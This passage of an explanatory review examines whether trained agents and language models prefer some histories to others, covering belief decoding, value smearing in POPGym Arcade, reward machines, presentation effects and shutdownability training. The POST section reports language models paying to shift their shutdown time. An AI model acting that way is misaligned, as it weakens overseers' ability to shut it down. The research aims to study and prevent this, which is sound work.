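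These leftover distinctions matter because an agent's choices can depend only on differences that its memory preserves. But a memory can preserve a difference without the agent caring about it. The networks' memories were also compact, in that two to four dimensions captured 88–97% of the variation in hidden states that had 64 or 512 dimensions. But the figure for untrained networks was 93–98%, so the compactness isn't evidence that training produced belief tracking.

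### Finding beliefs inside the network

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) looked for beliefs in a wider range of agents. They trained agents in a T-shaped maze where a signal at the start shows which way the treasure lies, and the agent has to remember it along a corridor up to 100 steps long. They estimated how many bits of information the agent's hidden state carried about the correct belief. In the 50-step maze, agents that carried more information earned more reward (a correlation of 0.82), and none earned the maximum reward with less than 5 bits. The best had about 6.5 bits, close to the theoretical ceiling of 6.67. When the researchers added random variables irrelevant to the task, the hidden state's information about them fell during training.

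Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, simulated experiments in which mice smell an odour and then wait for a drink. In one version the drink always came, and in the other it failed to arrive 10% of the time. They trained networks only to predict future reward. A linear readout of the hidden state explained 61% of the variance in the correct beliefs in the first version, up from 38% before training, and 67% in the second, up from 41%. Networks with just two hidden units could also predict reward accurately, but their hidden states looked much less like beliefs. An agent can therefore learn the values it needs without representing the full belief state.

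Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can use all the earlier inputs within their context window rather than carrying a single hidden state forward. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers to predict symbols from processes with three to five hidden states. In one process, many belief states lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but to different predictions further ahead. Distances between the transformer's internal representations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95), and matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The transformer had therefore kept information that was useful only for later predictions. The researchers did not test whether it updates this information by anything like Bayes' rule.

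Decoding a belief from a network is limited evidence that the network tracks beliefs. A belief is a function of the history, so a network that simply stores its whole history also contains the information needed to calculate the belief. With a powerful enough decoder, a researcher can extract beliefs even from an untrained network. Hennig and colleagues found that some untrained networks could support accurate reward predictions and a belief readout, although their activity over time did not resemble belief updating. Successful decoding is also limited evidence of what an agent wants, because an agent with a goal about its past may still need accurate beliefs to achieve it.

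For this reason, Kuo and colleagues repeated the two-way translation test on six classes of tasks, including drifting bandits. Standard recurrent agents earned near-optimal returns in most of them, but their hidden states again failed to match the minimal belief state. The researchers then trained part of the agent to predict the next observation and reward, and gave the part that chooses actions only a narrow summary from this predictor. The summary was consistently closer to the correct belief state than the standard agents' hidden states were.

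In one task, ten machines give rewards of 1 or 5. An eleventh never gives more than 1, but the size of its reward indicates which machine gives 5. The standard agent learned to try the eleventh machine first but did not consistently use the information it gained. The agent with the predictor learned to use it. Since both agents trained on the same rewards, the standard agent seems to have had trouble learning to use the information, and we don't need to assume that it preferred certain histories.

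### What happens when a transformer rereads a reordered past?

The most direct matched-state test so far concerns in-context reinforcement learning, in which a transformer adapts to a list of past actions and rewards without any change to its weights. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, studied the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which is trained to read a record of slot-machine pulls and name the machine that is actually best.

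In theory, a perfectly trained DPT should behave like Thompson sampling, which draws one set of payoff rates from the current belief and picks the machine that would be best if those rates were true. It should therefore choose each machine with the probability, under that belief, that the machine is best. This makes DPT easier to test than the earlier bandit agents, because two histories that support the same belief should give identical action probabilities, even when a difference would not reduce the expected payoff.

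Chen and colleagues changed the record in two ways that kept each machine's number of pulls and total reward the same. They either sorted the pulls from lowest reward to highest or replaced the individual rewards with different ones. They used the second change only where rewards vary continuously with a known spread, because in that case the number of pulls and the total reward contain all the relevant information.

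Across 5,000 random environments per test, both changes systematically shifted DPT's action probabilities at every record length tested. For bandits with independent machines, every p-value was below 10⁻⁷⁹. With so many paired comparisons, even a small shift can produce a tiny p-value if it is consistent, so the effect is real but may be small. Good performance is weak evidence that an agent treats equivalent histories alike. Another version of the model, trained to predict the next action and reward in records of Thompson sampling, earned nearly the same reward as Thompson sampling on one type of bandit and still failed the test.

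The researchers also rebuilt DPT so that order could not affect it. Sorting then made no difference, as the design guaranteed, but replacing the individual rewards still made a difference, so sensitivity to order was only part of the problem.

These results make it very unlikely that DPT is an exact belief tracker of the kind the theory describes, but they don't show that it cares about its past. Records sorted from the lowest reward to the highest would almost never occur in training, and a network may handle unfamiliar inputs badly. DPT may also have learned to give recent rewards extra weight, which would make sense if the machines' rewards changed over time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion about the original DPT assumes that its implicit model of the rewards has no such dependence on the past. A preference is the least likely explanation, because the correct answer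 in training was always the best machine, regardless of the order of the rewards.

### What would a goal about the past look like?

Suppose an agent likes to stay with a machine that paid out on its first pull. In the example with fixed payoff rates, it might stay after win-loss-loss-win and switch to the 55% machine after loss-win-win-loss. An agent that wrongly believes the machines drift would make the same choices. To tell these agents apart, the experimenter could display the first machine's true rate, 50%, before the last pull, using a type of display that the agent learned to rely on in training. The past results would then add no information about the payoff. An agent that cares only about winning and uses the display should switch after both histories, while one that prefers a machine that paid out on its first pull might still stay after win-loss-loss-win.

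The experimenter could then raise the second machine's rate until the agent leaves. If the agent always leaves at around 58%, it is willing to give up about 8 percentage points in its chance of winning to stay. As with the unfinished project, a stable cutoff across new machines and labels would suggest that the agent has a preference rather than that it is making an error.

None of these studies ran such a test. Hennig and colleagues, like Shai and colleagues, studied networks that only made predictions, so the networks could not show a preference between actions. Lambrechts and colleagues trained agents that act, but they measured the information in memory and the reward earned. Chen and colleagues could have detected the effect of a preference on action probabilities, but their method cannot distinguish it from the effect of an error or an unusual belief.

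The tasks also gave the agents little reason to develop such a preference. A slot machine's payout doesn't depend on whether the agent has been loyal to it, so training should tend to remove loyalty that reduces reward. It may not remove loyalty that only breaks ties, since that doesn't affect reward. These studies therefore provide little evidence about what agents would come to prefer if their rewards depended on the past.

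Even with rewards like that, an agent could look as if it only tracks beliefs. *The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a task where every situation looks the same and the agent earns a reward only if it takes three particular actions in order. The reward depends on what the agent has done, so the agent has to remember its actions. But a researcher could define the hidden state as the agent's progress through the sequence, decode an accurate belief about that progress from its memory, and conclude that the agent merely tracks beliefs. As with the coding agent's detour, that conclusion depends on how the researcher defined the state.

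## Do agents with memory give weight to history that no longer matters?

The slot-machine agents needed their memories because past payouts were evidence about future ones. Studying an agent that has a memory but doesn't need it helps show whether agents also react to irrelevant history. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *POPGym Arcade*, built a collection of simple video games that make such a test possible. They presented a revised version, *Investigating Memory in RL with POPGym Arcade*, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

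### The same game with and without hidden information

The revised collection has ten games, each in two versions that differ only in what the agent sees. In Battleship, the agent moves a cursor around a grid and fires at hidden ships. The fully observable version keeps every past hit and miss on the screen, while the partly observable version shows only the result for the square under the cursor. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The fully observable version shows the cart, the pole and arrows for their velocities. The partly observable version hides the cart and pole after the first step, so the agent has to work out their positions from the arrows it has seen.

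Many reinforcement-learning agents choose by Q-values. A Q-value is an estimate of the discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes a particular action now, and the action with the highest Q-value is called the greedy action. In the fully observable games, the correct Q-values are known to depend only on the current frame:

Q*(o₀, …, oₙ, a) = Q*(oₙ, a)

Here oₜ is the frame at step t, a is an action, and Q* is the Q-value under optimal play. Changing an earlier frame should make no difference. This holds only if the current frame is a complete state, as Wang and colleagues say it is in the fully observable versions.

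They trained agents with seven kinds of memory and agents with no memory, and repeated each run with five random seeds. The memories included transformers, a standard recurrent network called the gated recurrent unit (GRU), and the linear recurrent unit (LRU), which keeps a decaying sum of its inputs. A separate connection passed the current frame directly to the layers that estimate Q-values, so the agents could have learned to ignore their memories.

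### Measuring the influence of old frames

To measure how much each past frame matters, Wang and colleagues calculate how sensitive the current Q-values are to its pixels. For an episode that has reached step n, the influence of frame t is

z(t) = Σₐ ‖∇ₒₜ Q(ŝₙ, a)‖₁

where ŝₙ is the memory's output at step n. In words, they measure how much a tiny change to each pixel of frame t would change each action's Q-value, then add up the sizes of these changes over all pixels and actions. Dividing by the total for the episode gives each frame's share:

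δ(t) = z(t) / [z(0) + z(1) + … + z(n)]

The recall density is the average of this share over many episodes. To compare episodes of different lengths, Wang and colleagues express time as a fraction of the episode, τ = t/n. Suppose an episode has five frames with influences of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4. Their shares are 10%, 10%, 20%, 20% and 40%. If the game were fully observable and the agent's Q-values were correct, the last frame's share would be 100% and the rest would be zero.

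The trained agents were far from this. When Wang and colleagues divided episodes into thirds, the density spread across all three in every fully observable game, including CartPole. The first version of the study used only five episodes per memory model for this estimate. The revised version divided episodes into sixteen parts and again found that old frames influenced Q-values with every kind of memory, an effect Wang and colleagues call value smearing.

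Recall density doesn't show whether the past affects the agent's choice. Suppose the Q-values for left and right are 3 and 2, and an old frame raises both by 1. The agent still goes left. By Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's theorem, a preference can still be state-based when the past adds the same constant to the utility of every future.

The past could still be relevant in these games, because the training method estimates the rewards that the agent's own policy will earn. If the agent's later actions depend on its memory, what it remembers helps to predict those rewards. Wang and colleagues ran a test that rules out this explanation, although they designed it for a different purpose. They set the discount factor γ to 0, so the network had to predict only the immediate reward. On fully observable CartPole, earlier frames still influenced the predictions of an agent with an LRU.

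Their main experiments used PQN, a simplified form of Q-learning, but they found similar results with other training algorithms. Smearing also appeared in the three games they tried with DQN, which learns from a store of past experience. With PPO, which adjusts the policy directly, old frames influenced the policy itself.

### What happens if one old frame changes?

Wang and colleagues also tested whether changing a past observation could change an agent's action. They recorded an episode of CartPole played by an agent with an LRU, added random noise to one frame, and fed the recording back to the network. Although all the other frames were the same, the later Q-values changed substantially, and so did the greedy action. They call this recurrent-state contamination.

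In the first version of the study, noise from 50 steps earlier still changed the greedy action, but noise from 100 steps earlier changed only the Q-values. In the revised version, noise changed the action at both distances. That version also measures the Q-values relative to one another, which removes any shift common to all actions. Noise had similar effects on PPO agents with an LRU or a GRU, and on a DQN agent with a type of transformer.

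Wang and colleagues plot the changes for example episodes but don't report how often an old frame alters the action. They originally described the experiment as a proof of concept. If the current frame shows everything, the experiment is a matched-state test, and the agent fails whenever its action changes, unless the options were tied. If the cart and pole are hidden, the agent has a good reason to react to a corrupted frame, which makes it harder to work out where they are.

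A noisy frame also looks unlike anything the agent saw in training. In a second intervention, Wang and colleagues shuffled early observations, which also changed later greedy actions. Each shuffled frame is still realistic, but the order may be unfamiliar, as it was when Chen and colleagues sorted a transformer's record of slot-machine pulls.

### Does irrelevant history make agents play worse?

An agent can be sensitive to old frames without losing any reward. The table gives the revised study's average scores, on a scale from −1 to 1, for the fully observable version of each game and then for the partly observable one.

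| Memory | CartPole (easy) | Battleship (easy) | Navigator (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 / 0.86 | 0.70 / 0.20 | 0.94 / −0.07 |
| LRU | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.94 / 0.40 |
| MinGRU, a simplified GRU | 0.98 / 0.87 | 0.63 / 0.51 | 0.13 / 0.09 |
| Transformer | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.20 / 0.13 | −0.49 / −0.49 |

In Navigator, the agent has to reach a treasure without touching explosives. Although old frames affected the LRU agents' Q-values, these agents did about as well as the memoryless agents in the fully observable games.

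The transformer did much worse than the memoryless agents in two of the fully observable games. Smearing may not explain the whole gap. Wang and colleagues used the same training settings for every type of memory with PQN, and they chose those settings using tests that did not include the standard transformer, so it may have needed different ones.

### How far back do other agents look?

*Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch, 2025) used a similar gradient method to estimate how many steps back an agent looks on average. On fully observed CartPole, the estimate was 1.9 steps for a GRU and between 9.6 and 12.4 for three other kinds of memory. All four scored above 0.9 out of 1, so the longer look-back seemed unnecessary.

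The higher estimates may be exaggerated, however. Within a window of T steps, the method averages each frame's influence over all later steps. It then counts that influence as coming from T − t steps back, which is the frame's distance from the end of the window, even if the frame only affected the very next action. Suppose an agent's actions always depend on the previous frame to the same degree, and on nothing earlier. Its estimated look-back would be

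(T − 1) / [1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(T − 1)]

which is about 11 steps in a 50-step window. In a task that only required agents to copy the observation from one step earlier, the estimates ranged from 8.4 to 12.3.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also ran a behavioural test that doesn't have this problem. At every step, they rebuilt each agent's memory from only its most recent observations, using windows of 1 to 64 observations. On CartPole, the GRU agent did equally well with every window length. An agent with LEM, a network designed for long memories, reached the maximum normalised score with four observations but averaged only 0.45 across all window lengths. Its play depended on how much history it received, even though CartPole requires very little. The researchers note that cutting off the history is itself a change from training, which probably explains part of the drop.

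Some agents with memory can learn to rely almost entirely on the present, at least in an easy game, which limits how far the arcade results generalise.

### Why might irrelevant history remain in memory?

Recurrent memories can retain a lot of information without being trained. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) kept the weights of agents' recurrent units at their random starting values and trained only the surrounding layers. Across 18 tasks, agents with a frozen linear recurrent unit (LRU) had an average score of 0.464, compared with 0.458 when the LRU was trained too. In another task, the agent saw a single cue and had to report it after a delay. Agents with a frozen LRU always succeeded with delays of up to 256 steps.

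Old inputs persist in the LRU because of its update rule. At each step, the memory multiplies its previous contents by a set of factors λ, each with a magnitude below 1, and adds the new input. An input from k steps ago is therefore scaled by λᵏ. If λ is 0.99, 37% of it remains after 100 steps. The later layers have to learn to ignore what is no longer useful.

Agents may gain little from learning to ignore old frames. In a familiar episode of CartPole, the previous few frames look much like the current one, so a network can predict reward almost equally well from a mixture of old and new frames. The mixture hurts predictions only when an old frame is misleading, as in the noise test. This could plausibly explain smearing, but Wang, He and Jin's tasks were all partly observable, and they did not measure smearing.

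Researchers have suggested several remedies. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent with a short, fixed window would eventually discard a contaminated frame. They warn that penalising large weights, a common way to simplify networks, could make the MinGRU retain old observations for longer. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues propose a training penalty for looking back further than necessary. Both teams left these ideas for future work. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can replace outdated information in memory, and they argue that agents need explicit forgetting mechanisms that training can adjust.

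### Is this a preference about the past?

An old frame's effect on Q-values is arguably a preference over histories. An agent ranks its actions by their Q-values, so when an old frame changes the order of those values, it changes the agent's ranking even though the current frame is the same.

Wang and colleagues interpret the influence of earlier frames as a failure to assign credit correctly, in which the network attributes expected reward to frames that have no bearing on it. On the project page for *Investigating Memory in RL with POPGym Arcade*, they describe the agents as "memorizing noise rather than extracting state." This interpretation is more convincing because, in the γ = 0 test, the network only had to predict a reward that the current frame and action already determined, so the influence of earlier frames looks like a flaw in the prediction.

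The measurements also don't provide evidence of a goal. Recall density uses the absolute size of each gradient, so it shows that an old frame matters but not whether the frame makes an action look better or worse to the agent. A preference should have a consistent direction, but Wang and colleagues did not look for one, and random noise would be a poor way to find it.

Smearing makes other matched-state tests harder to interpret. If any change to the past can shift an agent's choice, then different choices after two particular histories are weak evidence that the agent cares about what distinguishes those histories. A convincing test should show that the history of interest has a larger and more consistent effect than irrelevant ones, such as the two detours in Zhang and colleagues' robot experiment.

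Wang and colleagues trained their transformers from scratch on these games. They did not test language models, so their results don't measure how much weight a language model gives to irrelevant parts of its context.

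## Can training produce an agent that prefers some histories to others?

The arcade agents reacted to old frames although their rewards gave them no reason to. A trainer can give an agent a reason by rewarding it for how it reaches an outcome. If the agent learns to act on that reward, researchers can use it as a known positive case to check whether their tests detect preferences over histories.

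### What a Markovian reward cannot express

Suppose one inspection robot visits room A, then room B, then returns to its dock, and another visits B before A. They cross the same corridors and take the same number of steps. If each state carries a fixed reward and later rewards count in full, the two rounds earn

r(A) + r(B) + r(dock) = r(B) + r(A) + r(dock)

so no choice of state rewards can favour one order. Discounting can break the tie, but only by favouring the route that collects the larger reward sooner. If the rooms are one step apart, the first route's advantage is (1 − γ)(r(A) − r(B)). A reward for transitions could also separate the routes in that case, because stepping from A to B is a different transition from stepping from B to A.

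Some orderings are out of reach even with discounting. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, define a trajectory ordering as a partial ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. They ask whether some Markovian reward gives those trajectories discounted returns in the same order, and prove that for some environments and orderings none does. Their counterexample has two steps with two actions each, like the delivery robot's trip. Suppose a designer wants the robot to pair the north corridor with the lift and the south corridor with the ramp, and counts both other pairings as worse. The robot earns r(N) or r(S) for its corridor, then r(L) or r(R) at the junction, where its state is the same either way. The returns of the two good trips add up to

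[r(N) + γ r(L)] + [r(S) + γ r(R)]

and those of the two bad trips to

[r(N) + γ r(R)] + [r(S) + γ r(L)]

These totals are equal for every γ, so the good trips cannot both have higher returns than the bad ones. Any Markovian reward that makes both good trips optimal makes the bad trips optimal too.

Abel and colleagues also show that a computer can efficiently check whether a suitable reward exists, because each comparison between trajectories is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. To see how often no such reward exists, they generated random tasks in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, defining each task as a set of acceptable policies rather than an ordering of trajectories. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable Markovian reward, so the problem isn't confined to contrived examples.

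### Training agents on the order of events

Designers can overcome this limit with a reward machine, which makes the reward depend only on the environment's state and the machine's own state (*RM-VLM*, 2026). *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines can produce some rankings of policies that no Markovian reward can.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) train an agent in a simulated office to visit the left inner office, then the right inner office, then its starting point. It earns rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for these steps, but only if it takes them in that order. Visiting a room changes nothing in the office, so the agent's position fully describes the physical situation. The agent learns a separate table of Q-values for each state of the reward machine, which tracks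 its progress, so from the same square it can head for the left office if it hasn't been there yet and for the right office if it has. Krug and Neider prove that, with enough exploration and suitable learning rates, the agent's policy converges to an optimal one. Their methods outperformed standard reinforcement learning in their experiments.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) have the agent infer the reward machine from noisy rewards. In their mining task, the agent must find equipment, then gold or platinum, then a market, and it earns nothing for selling ore if it skipped the equipment. Their method learned an optimal policy. A standard deep-learning agent did much worse, even though it received the last 200 event labels as input. Giving an agent a record of past events therefore doesn't guarantee that it will learn to act on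 them.

The office agent is a good positive control for a matched-state test. If the experimenter defines the state as the agent's position, the test should show that the rooms already visited have a large effect on the agent's behaviour. Swapping the machine state without moving the agent should make it head in the opposite direction. As with Robot B, if the state description included the machine state, the same behaviour would count as a preference over states.

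### Preferences between trajectories of the same length

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, train agents to prefer some trajectories to others of the same length, but to have no preference between trajectories of different lengths. They call this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) and propose it as a way to stop agents resisting shutdown. They count an agent as preferring X to Y if it always chooses X, and as lacking a preference if it chooses between them at random.

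The agents collect coins in small grids. In the main example, a run ends after four steps unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one, so an agent that earns reward only for coins learns to press the button.

To remove that preference, the researchers group runs into a series. In run i of the series, a coin of value c earns

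λ^(N − (i−1)/k) × c/m

where N is the number of earlier runs with the same length as this one, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the highest coin total available at this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m makes the best short run worth as much as the best long run. The other factor lowers the reward for lengths the agent has chosen often. With λ = 0.9 and two short runs so far, a third short run has its reward multiplied by 0.9, and a long run by about 1.11.

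The agent can't see or count its earlier runs, so it cannot simply alternate. Suppose a series has two runs, and the agent presses the button with probability p and always takes the best coin. It earns 1 in the first run. In the second it earns about 1.054 if the lengths differ, which has probability 2p(1 − p), and about 0.949 if they match. Its expected total is

1.949 + 0.105 × 2p(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 0.5. Thornley and colleagues prove the general result that, in any series of more than one run, every optimal policy chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible at that length. A Markovian reward within each run could not make random choice the only optimal behaviour, because some deterministic policy would do at least as well.

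They trained ten agents with this reward and ten with an ordinary coin reward, for 131,072 runs each. They measured neutrality as the entropy of the lengths chosen, −Σ p(l) log₂ p(l). With two lengths, this is 1 if the agent chooses each equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Agents with the new reward averaged 0.99, and the others averaged 0.20, which means choosing the rarer length about 3% of the time. Agents with the new reward collected 90% of the coin value available at the length they chose, and the others collected 94%. The agents with the new reward had therefore learned to choose almost at random between lengths, but to collect the available value quite reliably within each length.

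These agents would still show no effect in a matched-state test. Their policy is a table indexed only by their position, the remaining coins and whether the button is there, so two routes to the same observation always lead to the same action probabilities. POST doesn't require a memory either, because two ways of continuing from the same point have the same total length exactly when they have the same remaining length. The agents are an example of preferences that depend on a whole trajectory's length, but not of preferences about the past.

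An agent might also choose randomly because it finds two lengths exactly equally good. In that case, a slightly better coin at one length should settle its choice, whereas an agent with no ranking between lengths should keep choosing at random. Thornley and colleagues varied one coin from a tenth to ten times the value of the other, without dividing by m, and neutrality stayed above 0.5. At 0.5, an agent chooses the rarer length about 11% of the time. But they trained new agents for each coin value, so the experiment shows what the reward rule produces, not how a trained agent responds to a better offer.

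### Do language models learn the same pattern?

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models. The first version, published in April, reported near-maximum neutrality for one fine-tuned language model. In October, the team published a correction in *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*. Some of the language-model results were partly due to the order of the options, since a model that favours the first option can appear to choose at random when the order varies. The team repeated the experiments with four larger models, randomised the order and let the models reason before answering.

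In a typical training prompt, the model could choose to be shut down after 50,000 timesteps and deliver an analysis scoring 5 or 3, or after 100,000 timesteps and deliver one scoring 9 or 7. The researchers sampled 32 answers to each prompt and treated them as one series. They then tested the models on 500 prompts about unfamiliar kinds of task. The models still almost always chose the higher-scoring work when the shutdown time was the same, but they now often chose the earlier shutdown even when it meant a lower score.

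A second test asked whether models would accept worse work in order to change when shutdown happens. In one prompt, a legal brief would score 3 after an early shutdown and 9 after a late one, and the chance of early shutdown was 65%. The model could cut that chance to 25%, but the scores would fall to 1 and 7. This would raise the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, even though the brief would be worse whether shutdown came early or late. Thornley (2025) proves in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that an agent that satisfies POST and some further conditions never accepts lower scores at every length to change when shutdown happens.

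In each cell below, the first figure is for models fine-tuned on ordinary scores, and the second is for models fine-tuned with the same-length reward. The last column covers prompts where paying raised the expected score by at most 0.6 points.

| Model | Neutrality | Pays to change shutdown | Pays when the gain is small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 / 0.80 | 87% / 68% | 71% / 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 / 0.76 | 98% / 93% | 91% / 73% |
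| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 / 0.65 | 86% / 66% | 76% / 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 / 0.88 | 94% / 75% | 93% / 71% |

With eight answers per prompt, even an agent that chose perfectly at random would average only about 0.90 for neutrality. Almost all of the randomness remained when the researchers kept the options in the same order, so option order doesn't explain the result.

Training clearly changed the models' choices, but it did not give them the full set of preferences that the theory describes. On the main test, all four still accepted a loss in return for a gain most of the time. Extra randomness alone doesn't explain the drop in how often they did so, because it would push rates towards 50%, and two models fell below 50% when the gain was small. The models also took the action at least 95% of the time when it improved the score at one length and lowered it at neither. Raising the randomness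 of the original Qwen model's answers barely changed how often it accepted the loss, although no setting made it as random as the trained version. The models were choosing between written descriptions of shutdown, and these choices may not predict what a model would do during a real task.

### When the reward scores a whole response

Reinforcement learning on language models often gives one score to a complete response or a whole episode of tool use. Two runs that end with the same correct answer can then earn different rewards. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains an agent for long research tasks, deducts reward for repeated searches even when the final answer is correct. If the agent makes several tool calls in a single round, its reward for the entire run is zero.

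Such a rule can change which remaining options are worth choosing. Suppose two runs have gathered the same facts, but one broke the tool-call rule early on. A correct answer earns more than a wrong one in the run that followed the rule, but both earn zero in the run that broke it. A fixed deduction would not have this effect, because it would lower the reward by the same amount whatever the agent did next.

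Some rewards also depend on length. *T²PO* (2026) describes a method that samples several responses to the same problem and adds a length reward to each one's task reward, based on how its length compares with the others. *Kevin* (2025), a project on writing code for graphics processors, tried a length penalty on a 14-billion-parameter model. The model stopped writing out its reasoning within ten training steps, and its training reward collapsed.

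Discounting also favours short runs, without requiring any preference about the past. *IterResearch* (2025) compares successful runs of 5 and 20 steps with γ = 0.995. The third step's reward is 0.995² ≈ 0.990 in the 5-step run and 0.995¹⁷ ≈ 0.918 in the 20-step run. *ProCredit* (2026) calculates that, with γ = 0.95, inserting a turn that changes nothing reduces by 5% the credit that earlier turns receive for later rewards. An agent that learns from such rewards has a reason to avoid future delays, but a past delay scales the value of every remaining option equally and so gives the agent no reason to rank them differently.

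### Why the reward does not settle the preference

The coin collectors show that a reward that depends on history can produce an agent that ignores history. The arcade agents show that the reverse can also happen. Abel and colleagues point out that a reward can either define a task or just help an agent learn it, and their theorems do not cover the learning process. A trainer might penalise repeated searches only to speed up learning, and the agent might learn to avoid them because they rarely turn up anything new.

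Many different goals also fit the same training. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a model by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár in which an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to optimal behaviour in the states it visited. We could then infer nothing from training about what the agent values in other states. The paper objects that trained systems generalise from similar cases, so an agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. This is a good reason to reject equal odds, but it doesn't show which similarity the agent has learned.

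Suppose a neural network learns the office task on a single map. It might value visiting the left office before the right one, or it might have memorised a route. To find out which, the experimenter could train it on many maps, then test it on a new one where the usual route reaches the right office first. It should take a different route if it values the order, but follow the usual one and lose the reward if it has memorised the route.

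## Do language models choose differently when options are reordered or reworded?

The order of the options distorted some of Cullen and colleagues' first results on shutdown. This is a presentation effect, a change in choice caused by the order, labels or wording of options whose content is the same. Presentation effects are easy to confuse with history dependence because a language model receives both its past and its options as text. Suppose a coding agent reaches a set of files after a detour, and the experimenter asks it whether to patch or rewrite the old module. Listing the rewrite first changes neither the detour nor the prospects of either option. If the agent's answer changes, it has responded to the layout of the prompt, and the change doesn't show whether the detour matters to it.

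Experimenters who compare two histories nearly always describe them in different words, so they need to know how much the words can do alone.

### Position and label effects

Models may favour an option because of its place in the list (a position effect) or because of its letter or number (a label effect). The two are hard to separate because option A usually comes first, but researchers can reverse the labels and leave the options where they are. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) did this with long lists of candidate answers. As the lists grew, models increasingly chose from the front, although the correct answers were evenly spread. The trend remained when the numbering ran backwards, which suggests a position effect. But *GYROval* (2026) describes a continuing dispute, in which one study attributes most of the bias to labels and another finds a bias towards "A" in 43 models even with the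 options in random order. Shuffling the options doesn't separate the two effects if the first option is always labelled A.

Position matters less when one option is clearly right. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer to each position in turn in a large set of four-option exam questions. The accuracy of the small model Qwen3-1.7B varied by 56.9 percentage points with one type of prompt. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 2.2 to 8.1 points, depending on the prompt, and models that reasoned at length before answering showed almost no effect.

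Product order affects the choices of shopping agents, which usually have no correct answer to find. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), agents chose the first of two products in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the sales cues being tested had little influence. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 selected one product 4.1% of the time when it was listed eighth and about seven times as often when it was listed first. The direction of the effect also varies between models. In the persuasion task of *PerSo* (2026), 12 of 15 models chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time, while the other three leaned towards the second.

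### Reading utilities from a single token

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured how strongly an option's position affects a model's choices compared with the model's preferences. Their prompts describe two investment portfolios by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk, and end with "I choose Option". The model completes the sentence with a single token, A or B.

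A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If u_A and u_B are the logits for the two labels and τ is the temperature, which controls randomness, then

P(A) / P(B) = exp[(u_A − u_B) / τ]

Economists use the same formula to model people who choose the option with the highest utility plus random noise. With τ set to 1, the logarithm of the odds equals the difference in utility. If a model gives A a 73% chance and B a 27% chance, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, so A's utility is about one unit higher. Buchanan and Foster read the logits from seven open-weight models and relied mainly on repeated answers for five commercial models.

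The formula works for any logits, even ones that are inconsistent across prompts, so it doesn't show that a model has stable preferences. Buchanan and Foster tested for stability separately by presenting each pair of portfolios in both orders. If portfolio X is worth v more than Y, and coming first is worth b, the log-odds for the first option are v + b when X comes first and −v + b when Y does. Subtracting the second from the first removes the position effect, and half the result is v.

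On these corrected measures, the models were highly consistent about money. All 12 gave the higher probability to a portfolio with more return and less risk in every such comparison, and their rankings rarely formed cycles. Buchanan and Foster also fitted the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. Every model had a positive β, from about 0.003 to 0.011. Consider a portfolio that returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%, and one that returns 6% with a standard deviation of 15%. With β at 0.003 the riskier portfolio has the higher utility, 7.0 against 5.2. With β at 0.011 the safer one wins, 3.1 against −1.0.

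The models were much less consistent when the two portfolios were identical. Buchanan and Foster's index for this test is 1 if a model splits its probability equally between the two labels and 0 if it puts it all on one label. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.836, a split of about 58 to 42. GPT-4o scored 0.009, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.000.

The order in which two portfolios are listed can decide which one a model picks, and so which risks an investor takes. In the paper's appendix, the researchers counted how often open-weight models picked the same position in both orders. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% of those where the fitted utilities were equal, so position matters mostly when the model has only a weak preference. These results contradict the paper's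 main text, which says that models favour a position only when the portfolios are identical and the choice has no consequences.

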